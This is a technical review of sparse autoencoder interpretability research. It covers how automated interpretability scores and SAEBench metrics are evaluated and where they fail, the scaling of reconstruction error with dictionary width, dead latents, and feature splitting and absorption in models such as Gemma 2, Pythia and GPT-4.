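Detection scoring uses an easier task, which is to decide whether a passage activates the latent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activate a latent most strongly and have it write a short description. A separate GPT-4o-mini judge then receives the description and 100 test passages. Half of these activate the latent, at varying strengths, and the rest are random passages that don't. The score is the share of passages the judge classifies correctly, so guessing gives about 0.5.

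A latent can get a perfect detection score and still miss many instances of its concept. Suppose the economic development latent activates on 400 of the 1,000 passages that name a development body, and on nothing else. Given the explanation "names of economic development bodies", the judge accepts all 50 activating passages and rejects the 50 random ones, because hardly any random text mentions such a body. The score is 1.0, although the latent misses 60% of the instances. Finding these misses would require test passages that mention a development body but don't activate the latent.

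Vague explanations can also score well when the negatives are random. If one in ten random passages mentions business or economics, a judge using the broad explanation would wrongly accept about five of the 50, and the score would still be 0.95.

Heap and colleagues mainly used a variant called fuzzing, in which the judge sees passages with particular tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place. This tests whether the explanation identifies the right tokens, not just the right passages. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one.

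Classification is also much cheaper than predicting a value for every token. The research group EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with its pipeline would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1 or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. EleutherAI also found the explanations similar to those written by people.

### Tests that start from a concept or a behaviour

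Sparse probing comes closer to testing coverage. For a labelled concept such as French text, the researcher finds the latent whose average value differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a simple classifier on that latent alone. If the latent is inactive on half the French texts, the classifier will perform badly. But the test only covers concepts with labelled data, and it uses the best latent in the dictionary for each concept, so it reveals little about a typical latent.

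The RAVEL benchmark tests causal effects. For a sentence such as "Paris is in France", it replaces some of the SAE's latent values on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit with no effect scores 0.5.

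RAVEL learns which latents to replace and doesn't use explanations, so it can show that a set of latents controls an attribute but not that any latent does what its explanation implies. Testing whether it does would require predicting each latent's effect from its explanation before changing the latent's value, which none of these methods does.

### SAEs on untrained transformers

If interpretability scores measure what a language model has learned, they should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on versions with weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so repeated words had different embeddings each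 time.

In fuzzing tests on 100 latents per SAE, the scores for the randomised models were much closer to those of the trained models than to those of the control. The pattern held across model sizes and layers, and also when some of the experiments were repeated with SAEs trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million.

A random network still gives each word its own vector, and later random layers seem to preserve much of that information. An SAE can then learn latents that each detect one word, and such latents are easy to explain. The high scores disappear in the control, which removes the consistent word vectors.

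One latent at layer 12 of the untrained Pythia-6.9B illustrates how limited these latents are. The three passages that activate it most strongly all contain the word "trainers", which means tennis coaches in the first, medical simulators in the second and Asics shoes in the third. The latent has a simple description, but it doesn't distinguish between these meanings.

Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of its total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

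H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that activates only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomised ones. Only the trained models had latents that activated on many different tokens and still matched their explanations. So the SAEs did capture something the language models had learned, but the average scores didn't show it.

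The first version of the paper suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later version says only that high average scores are not enough to show that SAEs give this insight. According to a commenter's summary in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but thought the automated pipeline partly explained them. The narrower conclusion seems right, and it is still a serious problem for anyone who cites an average score as evidence about the model.

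### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. One had a fixed random decoder, and another had fixed random encoder directions. The third had what they call a soft-frozen decoder, in which each column could move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more.

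For BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, the averages over three seeds were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 in detection scoring, and the one with a soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones and that the usual metrics therefore can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

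"Match" is too strong a word here. The two restricted scores in the paper's summary come from different SAEs: the frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for full training, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72. No single restricted SAE did that well on both. Across models, layers and designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 RAVEL comparisons. At layer 19, all the SAEs scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on RAVEL, about what an edit with no effect would score, so those scores can't be used to tell good SAEs from bad ones.

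The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A minimum cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction allows a column to turn by up to 37°. If a feature is at right angles to that starting direction, the column can turn until its cosine with the feature is 0.6, far above chance in 2,304 dimensions. The encoder is free to learn as well, so it isn't surprising that such latents have explainable activations.

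The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for detection scoring because it fixes the direction each latent responds to. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. The metric therefore detects a badly restricted encoder, although 30% is still a lot for latents with random encoder directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment on SAEs.

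### The 2026 benchmark audit

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) is the most systematic check of these metrics and audits six from SAEBench. Four of them are automated interpretability (a form of detection scoring), RAVEL, sparse probing on five datasets, and sae-probes, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets. The other two use classifiers to test the effect of removing latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two attributes, such as profession and gender, and checks whether removing the latents for one attribute corrects it. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether removing the latents for one profession damages the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for others.

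In one test, Chanin made two versions of a Gemma Scope SAE with known defects. The first had a shuffled decoder, which left every latent's activations unchanged but gave it the wrong direction. The second had random weights and the same L0 as the original.

| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
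| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Automated interpretability and both kinds of probing can't detect a completely wrong decoder, so a high score on these measures is no evidence that steering with a latent will have the expected effect. The automated score also has a narrow useful range, since the random SAE scored 0.694 and training added only about 0.1 on this SAE with these settings.

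SCR and TPP detect the shuffled decoder but fail more basic tests. Chanin followed four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training and found that both scores fell as training continued when the metrics removed 500 latents. He also used synthetic activations with known features to compare each metric's ranking of 35 trained SAEs and a few controls with how closely their decoder columns matched the true directions. At the standard setting of 10 removed latents, the rank correlation was −0.03 for TPP and 0.65 for SCR, but SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. With 500 removed latents, SCR's correlation was −0.64. Chanin recommends avoiding both metrics.

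Sparse probing performed better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs could be expected to learn. Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable metric overall and attributes this to its many datasets and better-tuned classifiers. He couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way because the synthetic features have no meaning in language and there is no language model to edit, so it is still unknown how well those two metrics agree with the truth.

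Repeating a metric on the same SAE with different random seeds shows the smallest difference worth reporting. For automated interpretability with 1,000 latents, the scores of two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. The minimum is 0.008 for sae-probes with five latents per concept. For TPP with 50 removed latents it is 0.083, nearly as large as the average TPP score of 0.094.

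Even a repeatable metric may be unable to separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, a design in which nested subsets of the latents must each reconstruct the activation, with three seeds per variant. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that stood out from the noise: four reconstruction measures, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL's main score. Automated interpretability was not one of the seven, so equal interpretability scores after a small change to a training recipe may mean only that the metric can't detect the difference.

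### What an average score can hide

A latent's interpretability score depends as much on the passages used for scoring as on the latent itself. Suppose the strongest tenth of a latent's activations concern economic development and the rest have nothing in common. An explanation based on the top passages would describe only that tenth. If the test also used only strong activations, the score could be 1.0. If it sampled 50 activating passages at random, about five would fit the explanation, and the judge would reject the other 45. If the judge also classified all 50 non-activating passages correctly, the score would be 0.55. Two SAEs could score the same on strong activations and very differently on the full range.

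Averaging over latents also gives little weight to the latents that fire most often. For example, an SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 60 might have 78 dense latents that make up 20 of the 60 active on a typical token. A random sample of 1,000 latents would include a dense one only about half the time. If dense latents score 0.6 and the others 0.9, the average over the dictionary is almost exactly 0.9, but the average over the latents active on a token is 0.8, which is more relevant to someone reading the SAE's output. Scorers also leave out dead latents, so an SAE in which half the latents are dead can score as well as one in which all of them work.

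An SAE can also reconstruct activations poorly without getting a lower interpretability score. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with an expansion factor of 2 and four active latents per token. These reconstructed the activations much worse than their standard SAEs but had similar interpretability scores. Their latents were explainable, and the score doesn't measure how much of the activations the latents leave out.

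The choice of judge can also change the results. For a latent in one of the randomised networks, the three strongest passages all contain the token "lat", in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". The explanation, written by a Llama 3.1 model, was "common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". A better explainer would probably have identified the shared letters and raised the latent's score considerably. A weak explainer may lower the scores of abstract latents even more, which would make a trained model look more like a random one than it is.

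Repeating the test with the same judge doesn't reveal this bias. When Chanin scored the same 1,000 latents five times, the averages had a standard deviation of only 0.002, but a judge can make the same mistake every time. The studies here used Gemini Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, with different scoring tasks and samples, so their scores aren't directly comparable. A fair comparison between SAEs needs the same judge, the same sampling of passages and latents, and a random SAE scored the same way.

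## Dictionary width and reconstruction error

Widening the dictionary is the most direct way to lower an SAE's reconstruction error without making more latents active on each token. In the studies that have measured this, each doubling of the width lowers the error, but by less than the doubling before it.

### Why more latents help less and less

At a fixed L0, a wider dictionary offers more directions to choose from. Some of the new latents represent rare features that had no latent before, and they activate so seldom that they hardly raise L0. Others fit common activations more closely, for example by pointing along the sum of two features that often occur together, so that one active latent can replace two. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an SAE with infinitely many latents and only one active per token could reconstruct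 everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible direction, but would reveal nothing about the language model.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses a simple model to explain the diminishing gains. In its most basic version, every feature is a single direction at right angles to the others and has strength 1 when present. Leaving out a feature that is present on a fraction p of tokens adds p to the average squared error, so the error of an SAE with M latents is lowest when they represent the M most common features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), the error falls as M^−α.

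Suppose that α is 0.5 and feature i is present on a share 0.5 × i^−1.5 of tokens. The error is then about 1/√M:

| Latents | Squared error | L0 | Frequency of the rarest feature with a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 1.296 | 1 token in 2 million |
| 40,000 | 0.0050 | 1.301 | 1 token in 16 million |
| 160,000 | 0.0025 | 1.304 | 1 token in 128 million |

Quadrupling the dictionary width halves the reconstruction error, so widening from 40,000 to 160,000 latents removes only an eighth as much error per added latent as widening from 10,000 to 40,000.

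The rarest features may also appear too seldom to be learned. A training run of 500 million tokens would contain about four examples of the rarest feature in the last row. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, the data required grows in proportion to the number of features learned. That holds if the frequency of the i-th feature falls as 1/i (Zipf's law). In the example above, the frequency falls faster, so four times as many latents need eight times as much data.

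### The 2024 scaling laws

The most detailed measurements here date from 2024. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and of a series of models with GPT-4's architecture, including GPT-4 itself. For SAEs on GPT-4 trained until the loss stopped improving, they fitted a formula for the FVU as a function of the width M and the number of active latents K:

L(M, K) = e^−0.50 · K^0.26 · M^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln K) + e^−1.32 · K^−0.085

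The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens, and it shrinks faster when K is larger. Doubling the width removes about 11% of it at K = 32 and 14% at K = 128. The second term doesn't depend on the width at all. The formula gives these values:

| Latents | FVU, K = 32 | FVU, K = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
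| Limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

According to the formula, an SAE with 16,384 latents and K = 128 reconstructs activations about as well as one with 131,072 latents and K = 32. Raising K therefore lowers the error with far less compute than widening the dictionary, but it makes the codes less sparse. The formula applies only when K is small compared with the dimension of the activations.

The row for 16 million latents is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE of that width on GPT-4 for 40 billion tokens, but didn't have enough compute to train it to convergence. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, the model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss when measured against a zeroed residual stream, which is a lenient baseline. Larger language models needed wider SAEs to reach the same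 error at the same K, and error fell more slowly with width.

Templeton and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between latents and training steps. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so doubling the width halves the number of steps at a given budget. They trained SAEs with many combinations, using the training loss (squared error plus an L1 penalty with λ = 5) as a proxy for quality. The lowest loss at each budget fell roughly as a power law of compute. The best width and number of steps also grew as power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. They used these results to choose the number of steps for their 34-million-latent SAE, the widest of the three they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

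That allocation gives each latent less data as the budget grows. If the best width grew as compute to the power 0.6 and the best number of steps as compute to the power 0.4, multiplying compute by 100 would multiply the number of latents by 16 but the number of steps by only 6.3. The number of tokens per latent would fall by 60%. This seems to conflict with the argument that data should grow in proportion to the number of features learned. Both can hold because the training loss depends mostly on common features, so an allocation that minimises the loss can leave many rare latents undertrained.

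Gao and colleagues object to choosing the width that gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute. Reconstruction error matters less for an SAE than prediction error does for a language model, because people use the SAE for its latents. Comparing errors across widths is also unfair, because a wider SAE has more latents to choose from and reaches a low error more easily. The alternative is to train each SAE to convergence. The number of tokens this took grew as M^0.6 on GPT-2 small and M^0.65 on GPT-4, where M is the number of latents. They note that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens per latent would approach zero. They recommend a training length between the compute-optimal one and full convergence.

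Later results mostly agree. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports results for SAEs trained on text embeddings of scientific papers. At a fixed K, the error fell as M^−α, with α between 0.12 and 0.18 and increasing with K. The GPT-4 formula gives similar exponents, 0.13 to 0.19, for K between 16 and 64. This is encouraging, but the comparison is inexact because the embedding fits have no constant term. The error also fell with compute, with exponents between −0.11 and −0.16, so ten times the compute reduced the error by 22% to 31%. Anthropic still used scaling laws to set the number of training steps in the recipe it published on its Transformer Circuits Thread in January 2025.

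### The error that remains

The constant term in the GPT-4 formula surprised Gao and colleagues, who had expected a wide enough SAE to reconstruct everything. They suspect that activations contain components with little structure, such as random noise, which wider SAEs reconstruct hardly any better. When they trained SAEs on pure 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, the error fell with width with an exponent of only −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small's activations, which have the same dimension.

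Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this leftover error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using open SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a linear map on 150,000 tokens to predict the error vector x − x̂ from the activation x, and tested it on another 97,000. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

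Missing features should cause this kind of predictable error. If no latent represents a direction, the error contains as much of that direction as the activation does, so a linear map can predict that part of the error from the activation. Errors from latents that activate on the wrong inputs are harder to predict linearly. Engels and colleagues call the part of the error that the linear map doesn't predict the "nonlinear error".

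In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary widened at a fixed L0. For example, a narrow SAE might have an FVU of 0.30, half of it linearly predictable, and a wider one an FVU of 0.20, a quarter of it linearly predictable. Both have a nonlinear error of 0.15, so widening reduced only the linear error. If this pattern continues, no increase in width will remove the nonlinear error. The fitted curve for the total error levels off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain as well. Both conclusions extrapolate beyond any width tested so far.

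The nonlinear error does not seem to consist of features that more latents would capture. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error separately, the SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its input less well and had less interpretable latents than the SAE trained on the other part. The simple encoder is not the main cause either, since a slower search for better codes reduced the nonlinear error only slightly. Each part of the error raised the language model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size.

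Wider SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as narrower ones. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well. So if an SAE reconstructs a particular kind of text badly, a wider one may not fix the problem.

### Curved features that use up latents

An SAE may also waste width on features that need more than one dimension. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface instead of a line, such as a circle for the days of the week. The SAE may keep adding latents around a common feature's circle instead of learning rare features if doing so keeps lowering its loss.

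Michaud and colleagues extend their model to cover this case. Feature i now has nᵢ latents and leaves a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ), and training minimises

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = M

If every Lᵢ falls as nᵢ^−β and β is larger than α, each feature soon has enough latents, and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to M. If β is smaller than α, that number grows only as M^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide covers only five times as many features.

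An SAE can use a very large number of latents on a single common manifold. Suppose the manifold is present on 10% of tokens and β is 0.05. If it already has n latents, adding another lowers the average loss by about 0.1 × 0.05 × n^−1.05. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, a latent for an ordinary feature present on one token in 100 million lowers the loss by 10⁻⁸. Adding a latent to the manifold therefore lowers the loss more until the manifold has about 268,000 latents. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, with one manifold and many ordinary features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

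Real SAEs may not behave like this. In experiments by Michaud and colleagues, SAEs trained on points from hollow spheres kept improving as latents were added, in some cases beyond 10,000, with a β of about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions. But when the points' distance from the origin also varied, as it would for a feature that can be weak or strong, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension for both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. The researchers consider this geometry more realistic and regard the result as the strongest argument against the problem arising in real SAEs.

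The simple encoder is probably the reason, because a latent can't cover a fixed arc when the strength (the radius of the circle) varies. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 is active within 26° of its direction at radius 1, within 63° at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5.

Measurements on trained SAEs don't settle the question. Michaud and colleagues estimate α from how quickly latent frequencies fall with rank in Gemma Scope SAEs. From slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their own model is −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative, which the model doesn't allow. They also looked for crowded decoder columns, which should appear if many latents covered one manifold. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. In one SAE where some did, the neighbours were all dead. This is evidence against crowding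 on circles and other low-dimensional shapes. It is weaker evidence against crowding on higher-dimensional ones, because even 10,000 random directions in eight dimensions are typically about 20° from their nearest neighbour.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound on the number of latents such a feature needs. If a feature has d dimensions and size t, and at most k < d latents can be active for it, then reconstructing all of it to within an error ε takes at least

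C · (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

latents, where C doesn't depend on ε. For a circle of radius 1 with one active latent at a time, an error of at most 0.1 takes 32 evenly spaced latents and an error of at most 0.05 takes 63. With two active at a time, four latents are enough for a perfect reconstruction, one for each direction along each axis. For an eight-dimensional feature with one active latent, halving the error multiplies the bound by 128.

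They also prove that an L1 penalty favours extra directions even when the existing ones suffice, because a code that uses one latent pointing straight at an activation has a smaller L1 norm than a code that combines several others. The proof assumes the best possible code for every input, which a simple encoder may not produce, and it doesn't cover TopK or L0 penalties.

Their alternative replaces single directions with groups of directions and applies sparsity to the groups, so one group can represent a whole circle. They compared the units that respond to month names in a layer of Mistral-7B. An ordinary SAE's top 12 latents accounted for 28% of the activation among its month-related latents, while the new design's top two groups accounted for 67% among its month-related groups. The design splits a feature into fewer fragments, but it reconstructs activations less accurately than an ordinary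 SAE at the same budget.

### Dead latents

Only the latents that activate in a wide dictionary contribute to the reconstruction. A TopK latent receives a gradient from the reconstruction error only on tokens where its activation is among the K largest. A latent that starts with a poor direction may never rank that high and so never improve, while the latents that do activate keep improving.

Widening the dictionary makes this more likely because the same number of activations is spread over more latents. With K = 32, the average latent is active once every 4,096 tokens in a dictionary of 131,072 latents and once every 524,288 tokens in a dictionary of 16.8 million.

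The share of dead latents rose steeply in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs:

| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The last step multiplied the width by eight but the number of live latents by only 4.3. Some of the latents counted as dead may activate too rarely to show up in the test's 10 million tokens. A latent that activates on average once per 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of never activating in such a sample. That rate is about one ninetieth of the average in a dictionary of 34 million latents with an L0 of 300.

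Researchers have three main remedies. Resampling gives dead latents new weights at intervals during training, and Gao and colleagues did this four times per run in their ReLU baselines, which ended with few dead latents. They also found that it helps to start each encoder row parallel to its decoder column. Their third remedy is an auxiliary loss, AuxK:

L_aux = ‖(x − x̂) − ê‖²

Here ê is a reconstruction of the SAE's error using only dead latents, typically the 512 with the largest pre-activations. Dead latents therefore receive a gradient that trains them to reconstruct what the live ones fail to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues added this loss with a weight of 1/32, which increased compute by about 10%.

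Without any remedy, up to 90% of the latents died in their tests. With AuxK and the parallel start, only 7% were dead in the SAE with 16 million latents, so a wide dictionary doesn't have to have a high proportion of dead latents. The comparison with Templeton and colleagues' 65% isn't controlled, since the language models and SAE designs differed, but both teams counted a latent as dead if it didn't activate for 10 million tokens. A low rate also doesn't show that the revived latents are useful, because a latent only has to activate occasionally to count as live.

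### What width costs

Each latent adds an encoder row and a decoder column, so an SAE with M latents and n-dimensional activations has about 2Mn weights. In an ordinary implementation, each training token takes six matrix multiplications of about 2Mn operations each, or 12Mn in total.

Take Gemma 2 9B, where n is 3,584, and suppose that an SAE with 131,072 latents needs 8 billion tokens, the amount Rajamanoharan and colleagues used at that width. If the number of tokens grows as M^0.65, as it did on GPT-4, widening the dictionary eightfold has these costs:

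| | 131,072 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.94 billion | 7.5 billion |
| Memory for weights, gradients and Adam | 15 GB | 120 GB |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 31 billion |
| Operations | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

The wider SAE takes about 31 times as much compute to train as the narrower one and, for a single layer, has nearly as many weights as the language model. It would take 64 times as much compute if the number of training tokens had to grow in proportion to the width. The same increase in width lowers the FVU from 0.42 to 0.36, according to the GPT-4 formula at K = 32. The compute figures exclude running the language model to produce the activations. For the narrower SAE, this takes more compute than training the SAE, at roughly 9 billion operations per token to reach the middle of the model, compared with 5.6 billion for training.

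Since only K latents are active, most of the multiplications are by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips these, so only the encoder's forward pass needs a full multiplication. In principle this reduces the compute by a factor of six, but they still had to split the 16-million-latent SAE 512 ways across their hardware.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reduces the number of weights instead. Each decoder column can have nonzero entries in only d of its n positions, chosen at random before training, and the encoder reuses the decoder's weights. On Qwen2.5-3B, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, setting d to 7 cuts the number of learned decoder values by a factor of 293. The resulting SAE recovered 84% as much loss as an ordinary one.

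That is a large reduction, but it severely limits the directions a latent can represent. A column that can be nonzero in only 7 fixed positions out of 2,048 can reach a cosine of only about 0.06 with a typical random direction. No single latent can represent one of the model's features unless those features lie along a few axes, which is unlikely in the residual stream. The main experiments also used only 4,096 latents and 200,000 training tokens, far too few to test whether the method makes very wide dictionaries practical.

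## Feature splitting and absorption in wide dictionaries

Reconstruction error falls as a dictionary widens, but this doesn't show what the added latents represent, and individual latents can become less reliable at the same time.

### Four outcomes of widening

| Outcome | Narrower dictionary | Wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | No latent for a certain chemical element | A latent for that element |
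| Splitting | One latent for base64 text | Separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII in base64 |
| Composition | One latent for "blue" and one for "square" | One latent for "blue square" |
| Absorption | A latent for female words, including "Lily" | The same latent, now silent on "Lily", and a separate "Lily" latent |

The chemical elements example comes from Templeton and colleagues' SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues found the latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in their one-layer model. The coloured shapes are a hypothetical example from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues found the "Lily" case in a small model trained on children's stories by comparing SAEs with 300 and 1,000 latents (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse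 Autoencoders*, 2025).

Only a new feature adds information that the narrower SAE lacked. After a clean split, the finer latents together are active wherever the old one was, so grouping them recovers the base64 latent. Composition merges features that can occur separately, such as blue and square. Absorption is the hardest of these to notice because the general latent survives. Its strongest examples still look like female words, and they don't show that it fails to activate on "Lily".

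### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Take a general feature p, such as "starts with S", and a specific feature c, such as the word "short", which occurs only together with p. Both are directions of length 1, at right angles, and both have strength 1 when present. An input containing both is p + c, and two codes reconstruct it exactly:

| Code for p + c | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent for p at 1, latent for c at 1 | 2 | 2 |
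| One latent along p + c at √2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The combined latent gives a lower loss under either penalty at any λ, because the reconstruction is the same. On each input p + c, it reduces an L0 penalty by λ and an L1 penalty by 0.59λ. The general latent must then be inactive on p + c. An encoder row of p − c achieves this, since its dot product is 1 with p alone and 0 with p + c.

Suppose the general feature p is present on 25% of tokens and the specific feature c on 5%. Absorption lowers the average L0 of their two latents from 0.30 to 0.25, because the general latent now activates on only 20% of tokens. It never activates when p is absent, but it misses a fifth of the tokens where p is present. If four specific features each occur on 5% of tokens, never together, and each absorbs p in this way, the general latent misses four fifths.

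Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that an SAE with an L1 penalty can reach this solution gradually. Let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with encoder rows p − δc and c, and decoder columns along p and c + δp. The reconstruction is exact at every δ. If the columns have length 1, the L1 norm on p + c is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Their proof leaves the columns unnormalised, so its L1 norm falls all the way to 1, which overstates the gain but doesn't change the conclusion. An L0 penalty also prefers the end point, but it offers no reward along this path until the general latent switches off.

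A toy experiment confirms the derivation. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features and recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, also absorbed features. Because it has a fixed number of active latents, using one latent instead of two for p + c frees the other to represent something else.

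Real features probably vary in strength, which makes absorption partial. When the general feature's strength varied in the toy model, its latent had a value of 0.22 instead of 1 on an input containing both features at strength 1, and a value of 0 when the general feature's strength was 0.75. Absorption also weakened when the specific feature sometimes occurred without the general one. When 5% of the specific feature's occurrences were alone, the general feature's latent reached 0.67 on inputs containing both.

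Composition arises for the same reason, since it reduces the number of latents active at once. With three colours and three shapes, six latents can represent every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with one active. With ten colours and ten shapes, composition needs 100 latents instead of 20, and a wide dictionary has the extra latents available.

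### First letters in Gemma 2

Testing for absorption in a real language model requires a general feature whose correct value is known for every input. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a token. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples in the form "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of a new token. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a logistic regression classifier) on the residual stream at that token, then found the SAE latent whose encoder row had the highest cosine similarity with the probe.

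*A is for Absorption* tested all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. None of the SAEs' latents identified a token's first letter as well as linear probes did. At a low L0, the latents rarely activated on tokens with the wrong first letter but missed many with the right one, and at a high L0 the reverse was true.

One latent at layer 3, in an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", although the probe classified that token correctly and the language model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its decoder column had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but its activation was about five times the first latent's usual level, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

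Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the language model's score for the letter S far more than removing any other latent did. This effect mostly disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder column. So the model's answer depended on the small absorbed component, and not just on the identity of the word.

To measure how often absorption happens, the researchers first allow for ordinary splitting, as in one layer 0 SAE where one latent detected a lowercase "l" and another an uppercase "L". If adding another latent to a sparse probe raises its F1 by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of the letter's representation. They then look for tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are inactive. Such a token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the answer has a cosine similarity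 above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next latent's by at least 1.0. If the probe classifies 1,000 tokens correctly and 120 of them meet these conditions, the absorption rate is 12%.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including smaller sets trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider SAEs and at lower L0. Bussmann and colleagues later measured an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. In that SAE, the latents that appeared to represent first letters lacked nearly half of the first-letter information a probe could find.

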